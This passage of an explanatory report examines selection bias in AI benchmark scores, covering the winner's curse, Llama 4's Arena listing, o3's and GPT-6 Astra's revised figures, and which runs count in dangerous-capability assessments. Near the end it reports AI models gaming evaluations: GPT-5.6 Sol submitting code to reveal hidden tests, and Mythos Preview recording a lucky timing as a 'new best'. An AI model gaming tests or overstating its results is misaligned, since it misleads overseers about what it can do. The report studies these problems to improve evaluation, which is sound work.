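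Selection could affect only the remaining three claims. At 27 variants and a correlation of 0.56, two were no longer supported. The third was outside the method's range, but a simpler correction that works for any correlation still supported it. On a later version of the leaderboard, a claim with a lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every correction at those settings. Rankings can therefore hold up despite hidden selection, but a lead must be larger to be convincing when selection may have occurred.

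The method assumes that the noise in the lead is roughly normal, the competitor is fixed, and the variants' correlations stay above the chosen minimum. Its main calculation also treats test questions as independent. Yang and Chen checked the method on 12 known families by hiding all but the winning model in each and simulating the selection. The method was at least as conservative as it needed to be in all 12.

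The most important restriction on Yang and Chen's guarantee for frontier developers is that the set of variants must be fixed before anyone sees their test results. The developer may choose among the variants by any rule, but it may not use the results to create new ones. If it tests a checkpoint, changes the training to raise the score and tests again, the guarantee does not apply. Developers do use some test results this way, as Anthropic did with its harmful-request tests on Claude Opus 4, and counting the checkpoints would then not be enough to correct the final score.

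### When the winning checkpoint really is better

So far we have assumed that all the candidates are equally good, but real checkpoints differ, so a developer has good reason to test several and release the best. This is legitimate and benefits customers, whereas choosing the luckiest of five runs of one checkpoint does not benefit them. But the winning checkpoint's score is still too high on average, because a checkpoint is more likely to win if it was lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

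*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the quality of the choice from the accuracy of the score. It defines "regret" as the gap between the true value of the winner and that of the best candidate. In its simulations, picking the top scorer was the best way to keep regret low, even though the top score needed correcting. In the MMLU-Pro experiment with 64 shared questions, the chosen configuration was on average only 0.4 points worse than the best one available, but its score exceeded its own true accuracy by 3.5 points (the 3.1-point excess over the best configuration's true accuracy plus the 0.4 points of regret).

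Hu and Tang give a formula for the size of the overstatement. Let τ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true abilities and σ the standard deviation of each candidate's own noise, excluding any luck they share. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is

$$e(k)\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

On average, a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real. The rest is luck, so the winner's score overstates its true value by

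$$e(k)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

With τ = 0, this becomes σ*e(k)*, the formula for equally good candidates. The table applies the general formula to five checkpoints.

| Noise σ | Spread in true ability τ | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0 points | 1.7 points | 0 points | 1.7 points |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
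| 1.5 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 3 | 13.3 | 0.9 | 12.3 |

When the real differences between checkpoints are large compared with the noise, the top-scoring checkpoint is usually the best one, and its score is nearly right. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for candidates tested on more and more data. The selection bias builds up while the candidates are close together and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead. But on a noisy 20-task test, the same real differences are almost undetectable, and a 13-point lead may reflect less than one point of extra ability.

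The size of the overstatement also depends on whether the developer releases the checkpoint whose score it publishes. In the table's third row, the winner's score overstates the released model's score by 0.8 points if the developer releases the winner, and by the full 3.9 points if it releases an average checkpoint. The same applies to danger tests, except that the developer selects the lowest score. A developer that releases its lowest-scoring checkpoint may have chosen a less dangerous model, although the score exaggerates the improvement. Publishing that score but releasing another checkpoint would also hide a real difference between the two checkpoints.

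Hu and Tang tested their formula on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the researchers compared the top scorer's result with its performance on other questions. When the choice was based on 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average proposal was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The formula predicted this percentage with an average error of about 6 percentage points.

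In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, reusing the same questions round after round inflated the final scores. The final prompts scored 13 to 20 points higher on a reused set of 16 questions than on fresh ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Some of the improvement was real, especially on a task of sorting questions by type, but scores on the reused questions were a poor measure of how much. The study had small models improving their prompts, so the figures can't be transferred to frontier checkpoints, but they show how large the error can become when a developer uses one small test both to guide its changes and to report the outcome.

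A developer can introduce this bias even with one candidate by publishing the result only when it looks good. Suppose a new version is truly worse than the old one by one standard deviation of the noise, and the developer reports the comparison only if the new version wins. The new version wins about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that in those cases the measured gain is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

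The bias can arise even when developers hide nothing, because a public leaderboard also selects a winner from many noisy scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) studied a version of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries, where two models tied for first place at 79.2%. To estimate how much the winning score depended on the choice of tasks, the study repeatedly drew samples from the 500 tasks and ranked the models again. It estimated that the leaders' scores overstated their performance on similar tasks by 0.9 points.

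The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and Xu and colleagues point out that seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of those seven may still be real, because the previous leader's score was also inflated by being picked as the highest, so part of the bias cancels in the comparison. Still, 13 models were close enough to belong to the leading group, and a buyer should give little weight to their order within it.

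### Testing the winner again

A developer can remove the bias by choosing a checkpoint using one set of runs, then running it again and publishing only the new result. The luck that helped the checkpoint get chosen does not carry over to the new run. The new score may still be too high or too low by chance, but it is not biased upward.

The new runs must play no part in the choice. Averaging the winning run with four new ones leaves a fifth of the original bias. The developer must also publish the new result, whatever it is. Rerunning the test until the new score matches the old one is selecting again, so the threshold calculation applies to the retests.

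Fresh runs on the same tasks are enough when the developer chose among runs of one checkpoint and wants to know its score on those tasks. They may not be enough when it chose among different checkpoints, because the chosen checkpoint may happen to suit those tasks, and only new tasks can remove that part of the bias. The remaining error may be small for closely related models, as it was in Wang's comparison of two training runs on a 500-task coding test, but a 20-task test of dangerous capabilities gives much less assurance of that.

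A single estimate can still be imprecise after the bias is removed. Hu and Tang tested the first and latest instructions from their runs on 64 questions they had not used for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as many of the gains. Measuring a gain of a few points would have taken a few hundred fresh questions.

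Retesting can also correct the score without improving the choice. Hu and Tang tried a rule that used half the questions to choose a new instruction and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions in total, the final instructions scored an average of 1.6 points lower than those found by simply keeping whichever scored higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting a small test leaves less evidence for the choice, so a developer would do better to choose using all its existing runs and then measure the score with new ones.

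When new runs are too expensive, a statistical correction can remove much of the bias, but the analyst needs the results of all the candidates, not just the winner's. Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the best method depended on how much the candidates differed. The uncorrected score was the most accurate when they were very different, and cross-fitting was best when they were similar. Cross-fitting chooses a candidate on one part of the data and scores it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

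## What do the known cases of chosen or revised scores show?

Outsiders have documented three cases in which a developer's published capability scores differed from other results under the same model name: Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's o3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta privately tested many versions of Llama 4, and the one it listed on a leaderboard differed from the public release. The gap for o3 comes largely from a changed product and less computing power. Most of the changes to Astra's scores look like corrections, although OpenAI also had an openly stated rule of publishing the highest score.

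### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The operator, LMArena, converts these "battles" into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's skill from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Leaving ties aside, a model with score $s_A$ beats a model with score $s_B$ with probability

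$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a score at or near the top of the LMArena leaderboard. The score belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was not the version people could download. After users raised questions, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to please human voters, according to a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 battle results for public review and added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard. That version did significantly worse, The Decoder reports.

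Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version, but acknowledged deploying a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the benchmark. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" its benchmark results, but Forlini doesn't report which results he meant or what Meta had done to them.

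A few weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported how many versions Meta had tested. Its researchers, several of them from the AI company Cohere, combined records of 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and one to the start-up Reka, and found none from academic laboratories. Including Arena's separate vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43.

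The researchers could count Meta's private variants but had no access to their scores, so they couldn't show that the listed version had scored highest, or even that it was one of the 27. It probably was one of them, since the date in its name falls in March, when the researchers observed all 27. If so, the listing was a case of hidden selection. The evidence that the listed model differed from the public one is stronger, because both LMArena and Meta acknowledged the difference.

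The researchers suspect the practice was older and more widespread. In November 2024, Google took first place on the leaderboard, lost it to OpenAI six days later and regained it the next day with another version. A developer is unlikely to build two leading models one after the other in a week, so Google was probably testing them in parallel. This suggests private testing but doesn't show how many variants Google tried.

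### How much private testing could add

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated the benefit of testing several variants by simulating a family of models with an average true score of 1200 and recording the highest score found as the number of variants grew. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but its detailed account of the simulation gives about 50 points from 20 variants. These figures are inconsistent, because more variants should produce a larger gain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27.

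LMArena disputed the 100-point claim in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the size of the gain reflected their assumption rather than Arena data. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of this size. With 3,000 battles against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14.

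The researchers also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. They submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

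LMArena correctly replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But this doesn't refute the researchers' main point. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. With 27 equally good variants and the same amount of noise, the best score would be about 22 points too high.

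The 38-point gap between the two larger variants is more likely to reflect a real difference, since it is a little over twice its standard error. LMArena considers private testing useful because finding such differences helps developers choose their best model. That is a fair defence if the developer releases the winner, but it doesn't justify the Llama 4 listing, since people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that had impressed voters.

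LMArena also argues that selection bias disappears as new users vote. If the bias is $B$ after $n$ votes, a further $m$ votes reduce it to

$$B \times \frac{n}{n+m}$$

An 11-point bias after 3,000 votes would therefore fall to 5.5 points after another 3,000. Extra votes correct only for luck, and they come too late for a launch announcement. More votes for the experimental version of Maverick would have made that version's score more precise but provided no information about the public version.

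Private testing may also help a developer by letting it train on the requests that Arena's visitors type. The share of prompts Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as the judge, so this gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment also doesn't show that Meta trained on Arena data.

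The two sides also disagreed about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many variants as it has capacity for. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Both accounts could be partly true, since a policy open to everyone still favours companies that know about it and have many models to test.

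Part of the dispute over data between LMArena and the researchers comes from different definitions of an open model. LMArena complained that the researchers credited open models with only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when its own figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure excludes models whose weights are public but whose training data and code are not. The researchers' estimate for all open models is 38.6%, close to LMArena's. The researchers also found that LMArena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, although its official list of retired models had only 47.

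The researchers asked LMArena to publish every private variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead planned to label a model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the label once the model had 2,000 new votes after release. A developer that tested 27 variants would get the label, but readers still wouldn't see the other 26 scores.

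### o3 before and after release

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released a model of that name on 16 April 2025. o3's most striking result was on FrontierMath, a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI announced a score of just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). Two days after the release, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

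Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI's December announcement gave two results for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. He didn't know what the higher number meant and suggested it might involve extreme computing power, tools, scaffolding or a majority vote among many answers. The lower score is close to Epoch AI's later result, so the test settings may explain much of the gap. OpenAI chose the higher figure as its headline without explaining it well enough for the benchmark's staff to interpret it.

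The scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, are easier to compare because an outside organisation, ARC Prize, tested both the preview and released versions of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview version scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The 1,024-sample setting used about 172 times as much computing power and, by ARC Prize's later estimate, cost $4,560 per task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort.

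| | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Just over 25%, with a second score of 10% or less | 75.7% and 87.5% |
| April 2025 | About 10% | 41% and 53% |
| Model | Preview, then released version | Preview, then released version |
| Computing power | Unclear in December, possibly much more | Much more in December |
| Test set | Probably 180 problems, then 290 | The same type of 100-task private set |

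OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could process images, and OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, while the released model had no direct training on them. This difference may have lowered the released model's score, but ARC Prize had not tested a preview model without that training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

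The released product also did not offer the preview's level of computing power, OpenAI told ARC Prize. The extra samples in December had added 11.8 points to the preview's score, and going from low to medium effort added 12 points to the released model's. GPT-5, a later model, solved 29% of FrontierMath problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). A system that picks well from many attempts could achieve part of such a gain.

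**FrontierMath's problems also changed.** Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists this as one possible reason for the different results, along with OpenAI's use of a stronger scaffold and more computing power. The change in problems is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 solutions. Even if all of the solved problems were in the earlier set of 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on that set.

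Outside testers can also select results without meaning to. At high effort, the released o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this score off its leaderboard because there were too few answers, and warned that earlier answers were more often correct than later ones. About 30 answers were correct, so the score on all 100 puzzles could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. Publishing 82% would have made the released model look nearly as good as the preview.

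OpenAI had a separate conflict of interest over FrontierMath because it had funded the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned of the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, so it could have trained on them, but that access is not evidence that it did.

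The evidence therefore shows that the o3 product changed and that its headline score came from a favourable setting, but not that OpenAI tested several checkpoints and picked one that scored well by chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so these figures aren't directly comparable with newer FrontierMath scores.

### GPT-6 Astra's changing figures

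OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a blog post that it published, withdrew and then published again. Forlini, writing for Fortune, compared copies of the post saved by an internet archive and found that several scores had changed. OpenAI first blamed the withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage. It later said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that it had nothing to do with the scores.

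| Test | Model | First version | Later version | Further change by 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | Back to 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | Back to 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | Up to 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | Back to 83% |
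| ExploitBench, OpenAI's internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | OpenAI considering a return to 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | None reported |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | None reported |

Some of these changes helped Astra. Its hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell by half, and its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in mathematics briefly doubled from about 10 points to 20. Its coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. But both Anthropic models gained on the healthcare test, and the higher ExploitBench score for Sol, Astra's predecessor, made Astra's progress in hacking look smaller.

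OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have noise of a few points, depending on "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". It said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of what the available models could do. The explanation is reasonable in general, but OpenAI didn't specify which of the three had changed for each score.

The mathematics scores are consistent with noise. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and every figure in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of the remaining 41. Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34, while Sol went from 34 to 33 and back. Single runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. A change in settings could also explain the differences, and the totals alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

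The hallucination rates are harder to attribute to luck. Both models' rates fell by a similar amount, 2.2 points for Astra and 2.8 for Sol, and then returned exactly to their original values. A change in the test's settings or grading that was later reversed would explain this pattern better than independent reruns. Readers can't estimate the noise because they don't know how many questions the test has. A drop from 4.2% to 2% would be borderline statistically significant on 500 questions but far beyond ordinary noise on 5,000.

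Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, similarly complained to Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits the number of items. They also said that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so helps its marketing. They are right that companies have the motive and opportunity, but they didn't present evidence that OpenAI had rerun a test until it got a better number. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, considered late changes normal because the checkpoint, settings and grading are often still changing just before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed whenever they revised a score.

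OpenAI's reversals weigh against the idea that it kept the best number from each set of runs. It restored the worse hallucination rate for Astra and reversed half of the drop in Fable 5.1's score. The reversals are weaker evidence about OpenAI's original intentions, because a journalist may have been asking about the changes before OpenAI reversed them.

The blog post's disclaimer, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", is clearer evidence of selection. OpenAI ran models at several effort levels and published the highest score. Readers don't know how many levels OpenAI tried or what the models scored at the others.

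The choice of harness can matter far more than any of these revisions. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and the published post gave 99.99%, a change of little more than a point. In ARC Prize's own tests, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and about 63% with the standard one, a difference of about 37 points.

### From publicity to danger

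All three cases involve high scores that helped promote a model. None is an example of a developer choosing a low score to make a model look less dangerous, and the dispute over o1 isn't a proven example either.

Selection in danger tests would also be much harder for outsiders to detect. Arena's battles take place in public, ARC Prize and Epoch AI could test o3 once it was on sale, and an internet archive had saved the old versions of the Astra post. Outsiders usually can't get the helpful-only model used for a danger test, and developers keep many of the questions private because they are hazardous. The methods that exposed these three cases therefore might not reveal that a company had published the lowest of five runs.

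The ExploitBench revision shows why scores need different rules in product comparisons than in assessments of whether a model could be dangerous. OpenAI considered lowering Sol's result from 11.5% to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. That correction is sensible for a product comparison, but in a danger assessment it could hide an ability that the model has.

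## Which runs should count in a dangerous capability assessment?

A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability should usually compare its threshold with an upper confidence bound for the strongest checkpoint, calculated from a number of runs fixed in advance. Using the highest score from any run is also cautious, and Anthropic does this for many dangerous capability tests. But the highest score tends to rise with the number of runs even if the model stays the same, so it partly measures how much testing the developer did.

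### Five rules applied to the same scores

Suppose a developer tests four checkpoints on 20 hacking tasks, with five runs each. It has decided that only a score below 60% rules out a dangerous level of skill. The table gives invented results, in percent.

| Checkpoint | Five runs, in order | Average | Highest run | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40, 45, 35, 50, 40 | 42 | 50 | 60 |
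| Late snapshot | 55, 45, 50, 55, 50 | 51 | 55 | 70 |
| Helpful-only model | 50, 65, 55, 45, 60 | 55 | 65 | 80 |
| Release candidate | 45, 55, 50, 40, 50 | 48 | 55 | 65 |

The last column is each checkpoint's pass@5. The developer's decision depends on which rule it applies.

| Rule | Question it answers | Result | Danger ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the release candidate | How often does this version succeed in one attempt? | 48% | Yes |
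| Last run of the release candidate | What happened in the most recent run? | 50% | Yes |
| Best run of the release candidate | How well did this version do on its luckiest run? | 55% | Yes |
| Best score by any checkpoint | What is the highest score anyone has seen from this training effort? | 65% | No |
| Upper confidence bound for the strongest checkpoint | How high could its true score plausibly be? | 62.5% | No |

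A 95% upper confidence bound comes from a method that gives a figure above the true score about 95% of the time. For *n* runs with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation *s*, the usual bound is

$$\bar{x} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *t* is 2.13 for five runs. The helpful-only model's runs have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so its bound is 55 + 2.13 × 7.9/√5, or 62.5%. The bounds for the early snapshot, the late snapshot and the release candidate are 47%, 55% and 53%. The developer can require all four bounds to be below the limit without correcting for the number of checkpoints, because a dangerous checkpoint would still have to pass its own test.

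There is little reason to count only the last run. Doing so discards four fifths of the evidence, and a developer that decides when to stop testing can choose which run counts.

### The case for the highest score

Someone who wants to misuse a model can try again after a failure. A hacker needs only one working break-in, so the model's average success rate understates what a patient attacker could do with it.

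This argument supports using pass@k rather than the best run, which understates how many tasks a model can solve with retries. In the earlier example of a model that solves each of 20 tasks half the time, the best of five runs averaged about 63%, but the model would solve about 97% of the tasks at least once in five runs. In the invented results, the release candidate never scored above 55% in one run but solved 65% of the tasks at least once. A developer worried about retries should therefore use pass@k and set a separate limit for it, since the 60% limit was meant for single attempts.

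Retrying also helps only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can see whether an exploit worked, but someone with five different protocols for growing a virus may not know which one is right. In its o1 system card, OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking challenges, but for multiple-choice virology questions it scored the model's most common answer out of 32.

A better argument for using the highest score is that elicitation gives only a lower limit on ability. In the o1 card, OpenAI reports that o1-mini's success rate at ordering DNA online was 0% without a web-browsing harness built by the testing company Ranger, and 100% with it. The same harness lowered o1's success rate at finding the Ebola genome from 83% to 17%. No scaffold was best for everything, so taking the highest score across scaffolds was the sensible way to estimate what the models could do.

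Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the scaffold. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the older Claude Opus 4.6 made a program run 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic's threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which it considered equivalent to 40 hours of work. Repeated runs with the standard scaffold might never have revealed this ability.

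The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as adding safeguards to a harmless one, the developer should add them whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. This justifies caution, but the developer can also be cautious by lowering its limit or requiring 99% confidence.

### The case against it

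Suppose the developer runs the helpful-only model 20 times instead of five, and the average and standard deviation stay the same. By the earlier formula, the expected highest score would rise from about 64% to about 70%. The upper confidence bound would fall from 62.5% to 58%, which is low enough for a rule-out. More testing therefore improves a developer's chance of avoiding safeguards if it uses the upper bound, but reduces that chance if it uses the highest score.

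Mythos Preview has relied on lucky runs. Anthropic describes a session in which the model finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a "new best" even though the stable median in its notes was about 7.58.

Reporting the highest score also makes it hard to compare models that were run different numbers of times. One run of the helpful-only model would score 55% on average, and the best of 20 would score 70%, so a reader who saw both figures could mistake the effect of extra runs for progress.

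Noise can also push the highest of several scores over a threshold. On one long virology task, Mythos Preview scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, while Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79. The 0.81 is the highest score from several snapshots, so luck could explain both why it passed the threshold and why it exceeded Opus 4.6's score. This mattered little here, because Mythos Preview scored 0.94 on a second virology task and Anthropic was applying its safeguards for known weapons anyway.

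On the invented scores, the developer can't rule out the dangerous capability under either cautious rule. Running the helpful-only model more times would help only under the upper-bound rule, where it could show whether the true score is below 60%. Under the highest-score rule, the 65% would still count, however many lower scores followed.

The 62.5% upper bound accounts only for random variation between reruns of these 20 tasks. To draw conclusions about similar tasks, the developer must also include the noise from task choice, which raises the bound to about 69%. Fifteen more runs would lower that only to about 68%, so lowering it substantially would take more tasks. The bound also leaves out any skill that better elicitation might reveal, so the developer still needs a safety buffer.

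Anthropic doesn't use a single rule for which runs count. In the biology tests for Mythos Preview, it compared several kinds of figure with its thresholds for notable capability.

| Test | Figure that counts | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median rating | 2 | 2 |
| Biologists write a virus protocol with the model's help | Average number of critical failures out of 18 | Below 1.8 | 4.3 |
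| Biologists plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help | Single best plan | One plan that is credible and owes much to the model | None |
| Design of RNA sequences | Average of eight attempts | Top quarter of human experts; best human expert | Passed the first, not the second |

The best result is the right one to use for the catastrophe plans, because one workable plan would be alarming even if the other nine participants failed. The average is harder to defend for the virus protocol, since an attacker might be more skilled than the average participant. The choice made no difference here, because even the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

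Outside evaluators sometimes publish a range with their verdict. When METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A cautious reader can then consider whether the model would still be low-risk at the upper end.

### What a record of failures can rule out

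Developers sometimes rule out a dangerous level of capability because a model never succeeded in testing. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that the models didn't reach its Critical level for cybersecurity and that, in testing, they couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. The strength of such evidence depends on how many attempts the models had and how varied the targets were.

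A model with success rate *p* fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 10 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all 10 attempts about once in 18 tries, so the other models' 0 out of 10 in the UK AI Security Institute's "Cooling Tower" simulation is compatible with a success rate of one in four. Bringing the upper bound below 5% takes 59 failures. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for assessing AI systems, gives figures of 299 failures for a bound below 1% and 2,995 for one below 0.1%.

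Readers can apply the formula only if they know the number of attempts. OpenAI says its o1 table on DNA orders and similar tasks covers 10 attempts, but the table includes success rates of 17% and 83%, which 10 attempts can't produce. Six attempts could produce them, and if all six failed, a true success rate of up to 39% would still be plausible.

Running more attempts is an inefficient way to strengthen a clean record. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a tester who wants to know whether a model produces harmful output 0.1% or 0.05% of the time. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly helps distinguish them. Now suppose an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failure of that attack is nine times as likely if the model is safe. Kaur calculates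 that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide the same evidence. The attack's success rates are invented, but the example shows why better elicitation can provide more evidence than thousands of extra runs.

A limit on the risk from one attempt also doesn't limit the risk from a long campaign of attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous four-stage task in which the model has failed all 10 attempts at each stage. They ask how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but only 10 if the attacker keeps the progress made so far. The calculation assumes that a stage is no easier in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

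### Why repeats don't replace varied tasks

The formula for failures assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at one task often fail for the same reason. A model that lacks a crucial fact about one piece of software may fail 59 times in a row and still break into other software easily.

Suppose a model always solves 20% of the tasks in a field and never solves the rest. If a tester picks one task at random and runs it 59 times, there is an 80% chance that every run fails. If the tester picks 59 different tasks at random and runs each once, that chance is about 1 in 500,000. The 59 failures on one task are good evidence about that task, but the tester has sampled the field only once.

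Assessments also need repeated attempts, even when the tasks are varied. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. A thorough assessment should therefore include many tasks and several attempts at each, and report the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task.

Developers count runs differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected reports of zero or almost zero successes. OpenAI's report involved repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. A reader can't put any of these counts directly into a formula that assumes independent attempts drawn from the whole field.

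### Runs spoiled by cheating, refusals and faults

Leaving out a few runs can change a result more than choosing between the average and the maximum. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. For example, the model sometimes submitted code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests.

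| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

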